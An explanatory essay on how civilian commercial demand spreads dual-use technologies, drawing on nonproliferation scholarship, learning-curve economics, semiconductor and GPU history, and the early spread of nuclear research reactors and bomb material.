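# How Civilian Commercial Demand Spreads Dual-Use Technologies

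## What is a dual-use technology, and what counts as its spread?

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. European Union law applies the term to any item, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*. The list of items that need an export licence includes nuclear materials and lasers, as well as electronics, computers and navigation equipment. American export rules, in the passage reprinted by CustomsMobile, also include uses in terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. This broader definition matters because armies are not the only buyers who might do harm with a civilian product.

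A nuclear reactor generates electricity, but its spent fuel contains plutonium that a state can separate and use in a bomb. A small drone can survey a field or carry a blood sample, and it can also find targets for artillery. An AI model that writes code can help a programmer find and fix a flaw in a company's software, but it can also help an attacker find the flaw first.

Military funding drove many earlier dual-use technologies. In *Double or Nothing?*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery (2020) argues that the civilian sector now leads in areas such as machine learning and digital manufacturing, and that this makes the resulting technologies more likely to spread to other countries. Commercial demand, meaning what firms, hospitals, laboratories and consumers buy for civilian use, has therefore taken over part of the role of military orders and state programmes.

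Owning such a technology is still a long way from being able to do serious harm with it. A dangerous capability is an ability, held by a person, group, state or AI model, that could contribute substantially to large-scale harm. A power reactor alone gives its owner no such ability: the owner would also need a plant to separate the plutonium, a working weapon design and some means of delivery. (AI models belong on the list of holders because some of the skill may come inside the product, which is not true of a reactor.)

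Nuclear transfers show how wide the gap can be. Montgomery draws on a dataset of at least fourteen transfers, between 1958 and 2002, of technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, the two ways to make bomb fuel. Of the twelve recipients Montgomery names, four (China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) ended up with weapons. Libya, Iraq and Egypt never properly adopted the technology. Algeria, Iran, Japan, Brazil and Taiwan did, but no successful weapons programme followed. These eight include both states that could not build a bomb and states that chose not to; Japan, for example, had the engineers. Even so, most of these transfers did not produce a nuclear-armed state, though they were deliberate and involved some of the most sensitive technology in existence.

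### Four stages, and one buyer

Alexander Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* distinguishes three terms that writers on nuclear weapons often use interchangeably: "spread", "diffusion" and "proliferation". Spread is the whole process by which more actors come to hold and use a technology. Montgomery divides it into four stages: diffusion, adoption, integration and stabilisation. Different obstacles can stop the process at each stage. Proliferation is the spread of weapons, or of the capability to do large-scale harm; for nuclear weapons, it means that more states pursue or acquire them.

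Suppose a state-owned engineering works in a middle-income country orders a metal 3D printer of the type that makes hip implants and aircraft brackets. The order is genuine, but the defence ministry would also like the works to use the printer to make missile parts.

Diffusion is the stage at which a new user gains access to a technology. Montgomery's earlier paper lists four routes: a state can buy the technology, beg for it (that is, get another government's direct help), steal it, or copy it after seeing that it works. Commercial demand opens the first route, because a large civilian market gives the buyer many sellers and an innocent reason to approach them. Export controls are the main obstacle. Under the EU's rules, an exporter who needs a licence must tell the authorities who will use the item, where and for what. Even an item that is not on the control list needs a licence if the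 buyer intends it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. But that rule depends on someone knowing the buyer's intention, and a factory that really does make hip implants can plausibly hide it. When Montgomery wrote his essay, governments controlled the export of some of the metal powders used in 3D printers, but not yet the printers. The digital files that printers build from can be sent by email.

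Adoption means putting the technology into production or regular use. For the factory, this requires tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully pass on in writing. Riding a bicycle is a familiar example, and Montgomery includes weapons design. The printer's manual cannot replace a technician who has learned from ruining a few hundred parts. Large components are difficult to print, the metal builds up slowly, much of the work before and after printing is manual, and engineers know less about how printed parts behave than about machined ones. The factory also needs what Montgomery calls absorption capacity, which covers money, trained people, a supporting industrial base and an organisation able to experiment. If it lacks these, it may print brackets for years without making a usable missile part.

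China's attempt to match the American F-22 fighter suggests how much tacit knowledge can matter in copying a technology. China had material from cyber espionage, help from Russia and Israel, know-how from foreign investment, and sample aircraft to take apart. Montgomery judged in 2020 that the resulting J-20 still had inferior stealth, engines and avionics. The J-20 is nevertheless a stealth fighter, and a technology that falls short of the original may still be good enough for the buyer's purposes.

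Integration, as distinct from heavy use, is the stage at which an organisation rebuilds its systems around the technology. If the works learns to print good parts, the missile programme's engineers must still redesign, retest and retrain, because the programme was built around machined parts. The officers in charge may see no reason to change. The works also still imports its spare parts and powder. Bad government is another obstacle. Montgomery cites research suggesting that personalistic regimes, in which power rests with one ruler and his circle, pursue nuclear weapons more often than others and succeed less often. The ministry may also lose interest, as several governments did after looking into nuclear weapons.

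Stabilisation covers how others respond. Foreign intelligence services learn from unusual orders for certain powders that something is going on. Supplier governments tighten their controls, a rival sabotages the programme or builds a defence, and diplomats may press for inspections or a treaty. The state can also calm its neighbours by showing that its use is civilian, for instance by letting monitors in. Montgomery thinks such reactions can leave a programme worse off than if it had bought nothing, and he sees the history of the A.Q. Khan network, which sold Pakistani centrifuge technology abroad, as an example.

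He concludes that new technologies will probably have only a small net effect on nuclear proliferation, because each push toward it meets resistance. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) are much more worried. They argue that technologies developed since the Cold War, and their spread to new actors, put strategic stability in doubt. They use that term for a condition in which rivals deter each other and none has a rational reason to escalate to nuclear use. One reason they give is that some of these technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, which would give states a reason to strike first. If they are right, a steady count of nuclear-armed states is only partly reassuring, since serious harm could occur even if no more states acquire nuclear weapons.

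The four stages fit a state that wants a complex weapons system and has to reorganise an army or an industry to get it. A small group that wants to carry out one attack with a modified drone can skip integration, and crude adoption may be enough. The barriers in the later stages therefore protect better against ambitious programmes, which need a lot of organisation, than against simple, one-off uses.

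### Why some technologies resist agreement

Treaties are one of the reactions that can contain spread, and states have found them far easier to write for some technologies than for others. The label "dual use" does not explain this difference. *Dual Use Deception* (Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, 2023) points out that almost everything is dual use to some degree, and that every modern arms control deal limits something with a civilian counterpart. The paper proposes two dimensions on which technologies differ.

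Dual-use technologies vary in distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell the civilian use from the military use. It depends on whether the civilian and military versions differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how fast someone can convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to identify as military because of its guns and armour. A uranium enrichment plant is harder to classify because the same plant can make fuel for reactors or bombs.

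The other dimension is how widely and deeply a technology is built into military forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this "integration", but "embedding" is a safer term because "integration" is also the name of Montgomery's third stage. Technologies with many uses and a low cost per unit, such as drones, are deeply embedded. Nuclear technology is important but not deeply embedded, because it has only a few expensive uses, at sites separate from other activity.

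Each dimension creates its own problem for an agreement. When civilian and military uses look alike, states need closer inspections to detect cheating. When a technology is deeply embedded, inspectors see more than the treaty covers. An inspector checking that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones may also learn trade secrets and how the country would produce military drones in wartime. When both conditions hold, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", states refuse the only inspections that would work.

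| | Shallow embedding | Deep embedding |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on national intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones after 2006, space technology after 1970: proposals but no agreement |

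The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons illustrate the mechanism. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In 1978 Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused, but could not work out how to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal enough about American space systems to create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement. Vaynman and Volpe argue plausibly that bad relations between the superpowers were not to blame. The talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and in June of that year the two governments had signed a treaty on ballistic missiles, which by then were easy to tell from space launchers.

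The two authors divide 24 technologies into 29 episodes to reflect changes in the technologies, and count 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. They coded the episodes themselves, and only five fall in the dead zone. For one of those, motor vehicles, the entry records no agreement and no sign that anyone considered one, which is weak evidence that an attempt would have failed. Biotechnology since 1953 is the exception in the zone, because states did sign the Biological Weapons Convention, but without any means of verifying it. In the theory's favor, the authors left out components and support technologies such as microprocessors and communications, most of which would have fallen in the dead zone and inflated the support. The theory looks like a good guide to where verification will be difficult, but a weaker one to whether states will want an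 agreement in the first place.

Commercial demand can also help move a technology from one category to another. Vaynman and Volpe class military drones as easy to distinguish from civilian ones until 2006, when drones had many military uses and few civilian ones. After that, the two kinds came to look alike, and competition among commercial makers lowered the price of small unarmed drones and spread them through the economy. Satellites had made a similar shift from the 1970s, as commercial services added to their civilian uses. A mass market can therefore both increase the number of holders and make the technology harder to restrain by treaty.

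AI is not among the 24 technologies, but the authors expect it to fall in the dead zone. Evidence of military use would be inside the software, and few governments would let a rival inspect it when so much else runs on it. The authors suggest regulating how states use such systems rather than whether they possess them, but then nobody could respond until harm has occurred.

### Three questions in one

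The question of whether civilian demand spreads dangerous technology combines three separate questions, and people often mistakenly treat evidence on one as an answer to another.

Sales, prices and numbers of users can show whether civilian demand puts the technology in more hands. This is a question about diffusion and ordinary adoption, either of which can rise without adding any danger.

Whether a technology's spread gives more actors a dangerous capability depends on what the new holders can do with it, including whether they have the tacit knowledge and organisation needed to cause the harm. It also depends on whether other people's defences have kept up. Sales figures cannot settle either question.

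The hardest question to answer is whether commercial demand gives dangerous actors a technology sooner than they would have acquired it anyway, because this calls for a comparison with a history that did not take place. Montgomery's example is China's first atomic bomb. China had planned to use plutonium, but Soviet help led it to switch to highly enriched uranium. The analysis he cites finds that China could have tested a plutonium bomb of its own at about the same time. North Korea, a prime target of export controls, still developed nuclear weapons in 20 to 25 years. For commercial demand, the right comparison is a world in which the same technology exists but only armies and state programmes pay for it. Some dangerous actors would still have acquired it in that world, later or at greater cost, and the effect of the civilian market is the difference between that world and ours.

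## How does commercial demand spread a technology?

Civilian buyers place far larger orders than armies and state programmes do, so a technology with a civilian market is produced in greater numbers and for more customers. Montgomery expects a technology to reach new actors more readily when its unit cost is lower and commercial demand for it is greater. Demand's effect on cost is the easiest part to measure, although it is hard to tell how much of the fall in cost is due to demand.

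### How volume lowers cost

Many products become cheaper to make as their makers gain experience. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on how to invest in such technologies, traces this observation to Wright's 1936 work on aircraft production. In the 1960s the Boston Consulting Group found the same pattern in various industries, as *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) recounts. The pattern is a learning curve: unit cost falls by a roughly fixed share each time cumulative output, meaning every unit made so far, doubles. The formula is

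*C*(*n*) = *C*(1) × *n*⁻ᵇ

where *C*(1) is the cost of the first unit, *C*(*n*) is the cost of the *n*th, and *b* sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. If cost falls by 20% per doubling, then 2⁻ᵇ is 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32.

Suppose a portable scanner costs $10,000 to make at the 1,000th unit, and each doubling of total output cuts that cost by 20%. Reaching the millionth unit takes about ten doublings, which brings the cost down to about $1,080, or 11% of the original. If armies were the only buyers and ordered 8,000 scanners, output would double only three times from 1,000, and the cost would fall only to $5,120. In this example, civilian demand makes the cost almost four-fifths lower than it would be with military buyers alone.

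How many more actors can then afford the technology depends on how much money they have. Suppose the maker sells a scanner at cost for $10,000, and only 100 of the 10,000 organisations that want one can afford it.

| How budgets are distributed | Can pay $10,000 | Can pay $1,080 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rich organisations; the other 9,900 have $500 each | 100 | 100 |
| Each halving of the price doubles the number who can pay | 100 | about 920 |
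| Each halving of the price quadruples the number who can pay | 100 | about 8,500 |

The same price cut can therefore add no buyers or almost all of them. Where there are many small budgets and few large ones, as in the lower two rows, each halving of the price adds more buyers than the one before. These new buyers are also poorer and less prominent than the earlier ones, so governments probably know less about them.

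The product is also only part of the cost of a harmful project. If the project costs $100,000 in all and the scanner is $10,000 of that, the cheaper scanner lowers the total to about $91,000. Under the middle row's assumption, the number of actors who can afford a scanner rises ninefold, but the number who can afford the whole project rises by only about 10%. Learning curves therefore increase the danger most when the mass-produced item is the main expense.

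All this assumes that higher volume lowers costs, which ordinary sales data can rarely show. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) explains that cumulative output usually grows at a fairly steady exponential rate, so a cost that falls with output looks almost the same as one that simply falls over time as science and engineering advance. Causation can also run the other way, because a lower price attracts more buyers.

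American production in the Second World War helps separate the effect of demand on costs from the effect of costs on demand, because the government ordered weapons to fight the war, not because they had become cheap. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used an unusually large collection of data on that production and found that growing experience and general technical progress contributed roughly equally to lowering costs.

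If the same split held for the scanner, half of its proportional fall in cost would have happened over time regardless of who was buying. With only military buyers, the price would then have fallen to about $2,350 instead of $5,120, and the civilian market would account for a price cut of a little over half. Nobody knows whether the wartime split applies to peacetime products. It may understate the role of civilian demand, because earlier sales paid for some of the research that looks like general progress.

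### What else a civilian market brings

Revenue from one version of a product pays for the design of the next. A firm with a million customers can spread the cost of a new design across them, while one that sells only to a defence ministry has to persuade that ministry to pay for all of it. Civilian demand can therefore make a technology better as well as cheaper, and anyone can buy the improved version.

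The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that the profit motive leads firms in different countries to copy one another quickly, and that technologies with commercial uses generally spread much faster than purely military ones. He gives the example of railways, which let nineteenth-century armies mass troops faster than before. Merchants also wanted fast shipping, so dense networks soon covered much of the world, and no country could keep a lasting lead. Stealth technology, which has almost no civilian market and is expensive per aircraft, has spread to far fewer states.

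Competing suppliers also seek customers abroad, and some check buyers less carefully. Montgomery cites German makers of 3D printers as an example. Germany is strong in developing the machines but is thought to trail the United States in using them, so its makers depend more on foreign sales and have less incentive to investigate foreign buyers. Large firms usually employ staff to handle export rules, so states that want to evade the rules approach small companies or individuals, who may not know them.

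To sell to non-specialists, a firm has to make its product easier to use. The Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success* reports that successive generations of computer chips became easier to use as well as faster and cheaper, which opened up new applications and set off fierce competition. Ease of use may matter more than price to the spread of danger, because the buyer no longer needs tacit knowledge for the steps that the maker automates. But the maker automates the steps of the civilian task, and the harmful task may need others.

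Commercial demand also spreads the skill of using a technology. Once thousands of firms own a machine, colleges teach courses on it, repair shops open, and experienced operators take their skill to new jobs. Governments find it harder to control people than machines. Montgomery mentions that China hired a designer of the American B-2 bomber to work remotely on a stealthy exhaust system for a cruise missile. That designer learned his skills on a secret military project, but a civilian industry trains far more people, most of whom have no secrecy obligations.

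Technology also spreads through sales of used equipment. A hospital or factory that replaces working machines every few years has reason to sell the old ones, often through a dealer who knows little about the machine or its next owner. The buyer gets an older machine, which may perform well enough, at a fraction of the price of a new one. Later rules on new sales do not remove the machines already in circulation.

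Finally, firms have a reason to oppose controls that threaten their sales. A licence requirement costs a civilian exporter revenue, and governments care about the jobs and taxes that depend on that revenue. The larger the civilian market, the more a restriction costs and the more firms there are to lobby against it. Montgomery lists high-performance computing and encryption as dual-use technologies that governments tried to restrict and failed, though lobbying is only one possible reason they failed.

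Different civilian buyers help spread a technology in different ways. Hospitals will pay high prices for precision and reliability, so they can support a technology while it is still expensive. Research laboratories buy flexible instruments in small numbers, publish their methods and train students who later work elsewhere. Logistics firms buy whole fleets, which gives makers sales volume and a reason to standardise parts. Offices and factories in every industry want higher productivity, so they bring in the most users and put the strongest pressure on makers to build something an untrained person can operate.

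### Chips, from missiles to video games to AI

The main market for semiconductors shifted from military to civilian buyers. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) describes how Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented the integrated circuit, a single chip that holds many transistors, in 1958. The military paid for little of Kilby's research, but the prospect of large military orders led the company to spend its own money on it.

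In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use integrated circuits from the firm Fairchild, and the Air Force soon chose integrated circuits for its Minuteman II missile. These two decisions moved the circuits into large-scale production, according to FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018), and in 1964 Fairchild shipped about 100,000 devices for Apollo alone. Costs fell quickly as production grew. Mowery cites an estimate that the production cost of early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30% with each doubling of cumulative output, which was enough to create a civilian market. The total sales and government shares below come from Mowery, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

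| Year | US sales of integrated circuits ($ million) | Government share | Sales to government ($ million) | Sales to civilian buyers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1965 | 79 | 55% | 43 | 36 |
| 1969 | 413 | 36% | 149 | 264 |
| 1974 | 1,204 | 20% | 241 | 963 |
| 1978 | 2,080 | 10% | 208 | 1,872 |

The exact timing is uncertain, as a table on the website History of Computer Communications puts the government share in 1965 at 72%. But the government share clearly fell over time. Government buyers spent about fifty times as much in 1978 as in 1962, but civilian spending grew even faster.

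Commerce spread the technology among firms with help from the American government. The military wanted many suppliers. In 1951 Bell Laboratories, which had invented the transistor, held a symposium on the device for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 university scientists, and the armed services distributed 3,000 copies of the proceedings at public expense. An antitrust settlement in 1956 led Bell's parent company, AT&T, to license its semiconductor patents cheaply to anyone who asked. Later the military required each chip supplier to help a second firm make an identical product, which meant sharing designs and production know-how. Without these policies, a few firms might have profited from civilian demand for years while keeping the knowledge to themselves.

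Spin-off is the movement of a technology from military to civilian use, and the early integrated circuit is a classic example. Spin-on is movement in the opposite direction. By the 1970s civilian chips were improving so fast, and military purchasing was so slow, that chips built to military specifications often performed worse than commercial ones, although they could withstand more heat and vibration. In 1980 the Department of Defense started a programme to close the gap. It planned to spend a little over $200 million over six years but spent nearly $900 million over ten, and the programme missed its objectives. By 1987 the government was paying half the budget of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, partly because defence officials had concluded that military orders alone could no longer sustain the industry.

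Graphics chips are a more recent example of spin-on. To draw a moving scene in a video game, a computer has to do the same simple arithmetic for many points on the screen at once. Training a neural network, the type of program behind most modern AI, also consists largely of simple arithmetic done in parallel. Gamers' purchases had paid for years of improvement in these chips before AI researchers began using them in earnest. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation. Five years later, researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two Nvidia gaming cards and won a leading contest by a wide margin. Graphics chips then became the standard hardware for AI, including military AI.

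Civilian buyers can pay for a capability that neither they nor any government has thought of, and export officials can hardly put such a capability on a control list in advance. People who bought gaming cards in 2005, for example, helped fund chips that could later be used for neural networks, including those for drone targeting. It is less clear how much sooner this demand made such chips available, since governments were already buying supercomputers and someone would probably have built chips for neural networks eventually. The leading AI chips have since become expensive data-centre equipment, although researchers first got the technology through a cheap consumer product.

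### Why use lags behind purchase

Low prices and eager sellers make a technology available to buyers. Two theories about large organisations explain why buyers may then do little with it.

Horowitz's adoption capacity theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The financial requirement depends on the unit cost of the hardware and whether it rests on commercial or purely military technology. The organisational requirement depends on whether the innovation forces a military to redefine its main task or threatens the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. In an interview with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Horowitz said that innovations requiring a lot of money shift the balance of power towards actors that are already rich, while those requiring a lot of reorganisation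 favour newer and nimbler ones (CNAS, 2010).

The aircraft carrier illustrates the organisational barrier. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships and saw the new ship mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships, and they turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could strike by itself. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Even cheap, widely available technology can go underused until an organisation works out how to use it. Most of Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the middle of the nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them into a fast-moving army.

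Commercial demand strongly affects the first requirement because it lowers the unit cost. It has only a weak effect on the second, organizational change, since an air force will not promote programmers over pilots because of civilian sales, however high they are. Horowitz also acknowledges that the most important military uses of AI may require purely military research. If so, a thriving civilian market would spread less military power than it appears to.

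Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use and build on, take decades to spread through an economy. Firms need many people with the right engineering skills to use technologies such as electricity or the computer, and schools, universities and employers train them slowly. Electric motors were on sale in the 1880s, for example, but American factories made their big productivity gains only in the 1920s, after engineers had learned to lay out a factory around them. Ding calls this process "diffusion", but most of it falls under adoption and integration in Montgomery's scheme.

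Ding uses the theory to explain why Japan did not overtake the United States. In the 1980s Japan excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics. According to the summary in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the United States had a broader base of software engineers and computer scientists, so it used computers across more of its economy. Other factors may also have contributed, including Japan's financial crash at the start of the 1990s, but the case suggests that sales of the newest product can be a misleading measure of national strength.

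### Does either limit hold back a small group?

Both limits are weaker for a small group planning one attack. The group does not have to integrate the technology into a military or overcome resistance from senior officers, and it gets the full benefit of a low unit price because it does not have to pay for a fleet. The skills shortage Ding describes affects an economy that needs hundreds of thousands of engineers, but the group needs perhaps two or three capable people, and a civilian industry that is still short of engineers may already have trained thousands of them.

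*Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, a 2010 article by Horowitz, tests the organisational half of the theory on groups of this kind by comparing those that adopted suicide bombing with those that did not. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a group to recruit and train people differently, so it separates the organisational barrier from the financial one. Established organisations such as the Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it in the short or medium term. Among religiously motivated groups, very young ones were likely to adopt it, and the likelihood fell sharply with age. This suggests that habit holds back old groups far more than new ones.

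In *The spread of military innovations*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli dispute the test. After correcting what they see as faults in the research design, they find that suicide terrorism does not support the theory. They argue that the explanation must include a group's tactical incentive to overcome an enemy with better technology. In a later exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, they add that size is a better measure of a group's flexibility than age. If small groups are more flexible, or if a strong enough motive overcomes reluctance to change, the organisational barrier protects even less against a small, determined group than Horowitz's results suggest.

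Tacit knowledge often has to be learned from people who already have it. Al-Qaeda in the 1990s had money, weapons and committed members, and no set way of operating to unlearn. But before it bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, its leaders sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah how it had carried out such attacks, despite deep religious differences between the two groups. If an inexpensive tactic required lessons from experts, a technically harder one will often require more. A militant group also has to practise in secret, while a civilian firm can advertise for staff, call the supplier's helpline and make its mistakes openly.

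The difficulty of misusing a commercial product protects people only to the extent that the harmful task differs from the civilian one. If the two are nearly the same, the maker has already made the product easy to use, so a group that intends harm needs little further training and may need only the money to buy it. A group needs specialists, facilities and time when the harmful task involves many further steps that civilian customers never perform, and it begins to face the organisational problems of a small weapons programme.

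The number of people who hold a technology can matter even when the barrier to misuse is high. Suppose that one holder in a million has both the wish and the skill to do serious harm. The expected number of such people rises from 0.1 among 100,000 holders to ten among ten million, although the technology is no more dangerous in any one person's hands. This calculation assumes that later buyers resemble earlier ones, which may be wrong. The proportion of dangerous holders could fall because a mass market brings in many people with little skill, or rise because it also reaches people whom a specialist supplier would have turned away.

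## How did nuclear technology spread, and who paid for it?

The customers for nuclear technology have always been governments, universities, laboratories and electricity companies, rather than a mass market. Sellers knew who each customer was, and a sale usually required an agreement between two countries. The technology still reached about 40 countries in little more than a decade, largely because the governments that had it wanted others to use it.

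### Two routes to bomb material

Both ways of making bomb fuel, enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, overlap with civilian nuclear power.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need about 3%, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1987), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. Uranium above 20% counts as highly enriched and usable in a weapon, and weapon-grade uranium is about 90% or more. The same machines can enrich uranium for reactors or for weapons.

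The plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with highly radioactive waste until a reprocessing plant separates it. Reprocessing has a civilian purpose too, because separated plutonium can fuel reactors.

Enrichment is easier to justify on civilian grounds than reprocessing. Most power reactors need enriched fuel, although a country can buy it ready-made. A country can store its spent fuel instead of reprocessing it, as the United States does.

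### Secrecy, then export

The United States built the first bombs in secret with British and Canadian help, and in 1946 Congress tried to keep the secret by law, even from Britain. That same year, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of advisers under David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, while states ran only the safer activities. The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspectors alone could not police national nuclear industries, because peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps and a government can change its mind. The United States presented a modified version of the plan to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

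Secrecy preserved the American monopoly only until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Britain followed in October 1952, according to the timeline in CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026). On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the major powers should develop peaceful uses of the atom together. The programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, offered other countries reactors, fuel and training. Eisenhower also proposed an agency to monitor the spread of the technology. This agency, founded in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

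The main export was the research reactor, a small reactor that supplies neutrons for experiments, training and medical isotope production. The United States and the Soviet Union sent them to about 40 countries, according to the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2004), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Elimination of Highly-Enriched-Uranium From All Nuclear-Reactor Fuel Cycles*. The first ones ran on low-enriched fuel unsuitable for weapons. But scientists wanted more intense neutron beams and longer-lasting fuel, and the exporters relaxed their rules. By the mid-1970s most of these reactors used highly enriched uranium, usually weapon-grade. Ordinary scientific demand had put bomb material into civilian laboratories without anyone needing to want a bomb.

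Knowledge spread along with the equipment. By late 1960, some 2,500 foreigners had trained in nuclear science and technology in the United States, which gave their countries some tacit knowledge. The US Atomic Energy Commission also declassified reprocessing technology in 1959. According to GAO, it did so because much of the information was already public and because it expected reprocessing to become part of a large commercial power industry, which it thought was worth more than continued secrecy.

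That industry never developed in the United States, so the forecast of commercial demand that had opened up this technology was wrong. President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely in 1977, and when President Reagan lifted the deferral, no company came forward with a plant. The information still stayed public. In 1984 and 1985 the Department of Energy produced 258 publicly available reports, articles and talks on reprocessing, and GAO found that China, India, Iraq and Pakistan had obtained copies. Some of the material contained new information that could help a foreign nuclear programme.

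### Who the buyers were

By the autumn of 1960, the United States had agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation with 39 countries, according to a progress report sent to the National Security Council (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*). It had committed 22 grants of $350,000 each towards research reactors, about $7.7 million in total, and had paid six of them. The grants were a cheap way to encourage foreign governments and institutions to spend their own money, and most recipients spent many times their grant on the facilities.

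Electricity companies were buying very few nuclear plants. The United States and Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six West European states, had invited utilities to build large plants by the end of 1963 on favourable terms, but only one proposal qualified, for a plant in southern Italy. Only one group accepted an American offer to defer payment for fuel. Neither the United States nor Britain sold a large power reactor abroad in the fifteen months under review. Coal and oil had become cheaper, and uranium ore, scarce in 1953, was in surplus.

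The American government continued its nuclear power programme anyway. Officials expected it to need at least $2 billion during the 1960s, with public money covering most of the design work, experimental reactors and prototypes. Private demand came later. Manufacturers were starting to offer large plants at a fixed price in 1960, and utilities in North America, Western Europe and Japan ordered many reactors over the following two decades. But the utilities were buying a product that governments had paid to develop, and the research reactors had gone abroad before most of those orders.

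One reason a government would pay to spread such a technology, according to Lay's memorandum, is rivalry. American officials had heard that the Soviet Union would offer India a large power reactor on easy credit and without safeguards. A buyer with two competing suppliers can hold out for weaker conditions, whether the suppliers are firms or superpowers.

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested such motives on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers used nuclear aid to strengthen their allies, to draw closer to the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. He found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided their choices. The study is good evidence of whom suppliers chose to help, but it doesn't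 measure actual sales or show how much of the buyers' interest came from a real need for electricity or research.

Prestige is harder to measure, but the officials of 1960 cared about it. They reported 2.8 million visitors to an American atomic exhibit in New Delhi and credited the programme with making the United States the recognised leader in peaceful nuclear energy. Buyers may have wanted prestige as well. The officials also warned that some countries would have trouble using their new reactors fully, and in 2004 von Hippel counted about a hundred underused reactors with highly enriched fuel that he thought their owners should close. Underuse may reflect bad planning rather than a desire for prestige, but it suggests that scientific need was not the only reason for ordering the reactors.

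On this evidence, nuclear technology is a poor example of spread by commercial demand, at least in the first two decades. State money and rivalry between states drove most of the spread. Commerce's early contribution was mainly the promise of cheap electricity, which gave governments a respectable reason to export the technology.

### India's test and the recall of the fuel

In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada and the United States had helped to provide under a government aid programme, in which no electricity company took part. India separated the plutonium itself by reprocessing.

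Gaps in nuclear safeguards were visible as early as 1960. The IAEA rules then under discussion would have covered only reactors below a certain size and left out the chemical processing plants that make plutonium usable. According to Lay, India and the Soviet bloc opposed even these rules.

After the test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on guidelines for nuclear exports, including dual-use items. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2017) dates the group's creation to 1975. In 1978, Congress tightened American export law, and both superpowers began to develop low-enriched fuel for the research reactors they had supplied.

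Recovering the exported fuel has been slow. The United States exported 26 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for research reactors between 1957 and 1992, and 17.5 tonnes of it was still abroad, in 51 countries, in January 1993, according to von Hippel. In 1996 the United States offered to take back about five tonnes of this, and by 2017 it had received nearly 1.2 tonnes. Russia had taken back more by then, nearly 2.2 tonnes of Soviet fuel from 14 countries in 61 shipments. By 2016 an American programme had confirmed that 94 facilities using highly enriched uranium had converted or closed, and 29 countries and Taiwan had got rid of all their highly enriched uranium.

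The fuel matters because a thief who gets it can skip enrichment, the step that most needs a state's resources. In 1992 a worker at a Russian fuel factory stole 1.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium over several months. The factory's accounts did not show the loss, and the authorities caught him only through an unrelated investigation. He stole too little for a bomb, and few research reactors hold enough for one in their cores. But many sites also store fresh and spent fuel, and the US Department of Energy identified 128 research reactors and associated facilities with at least 20 kg on site.

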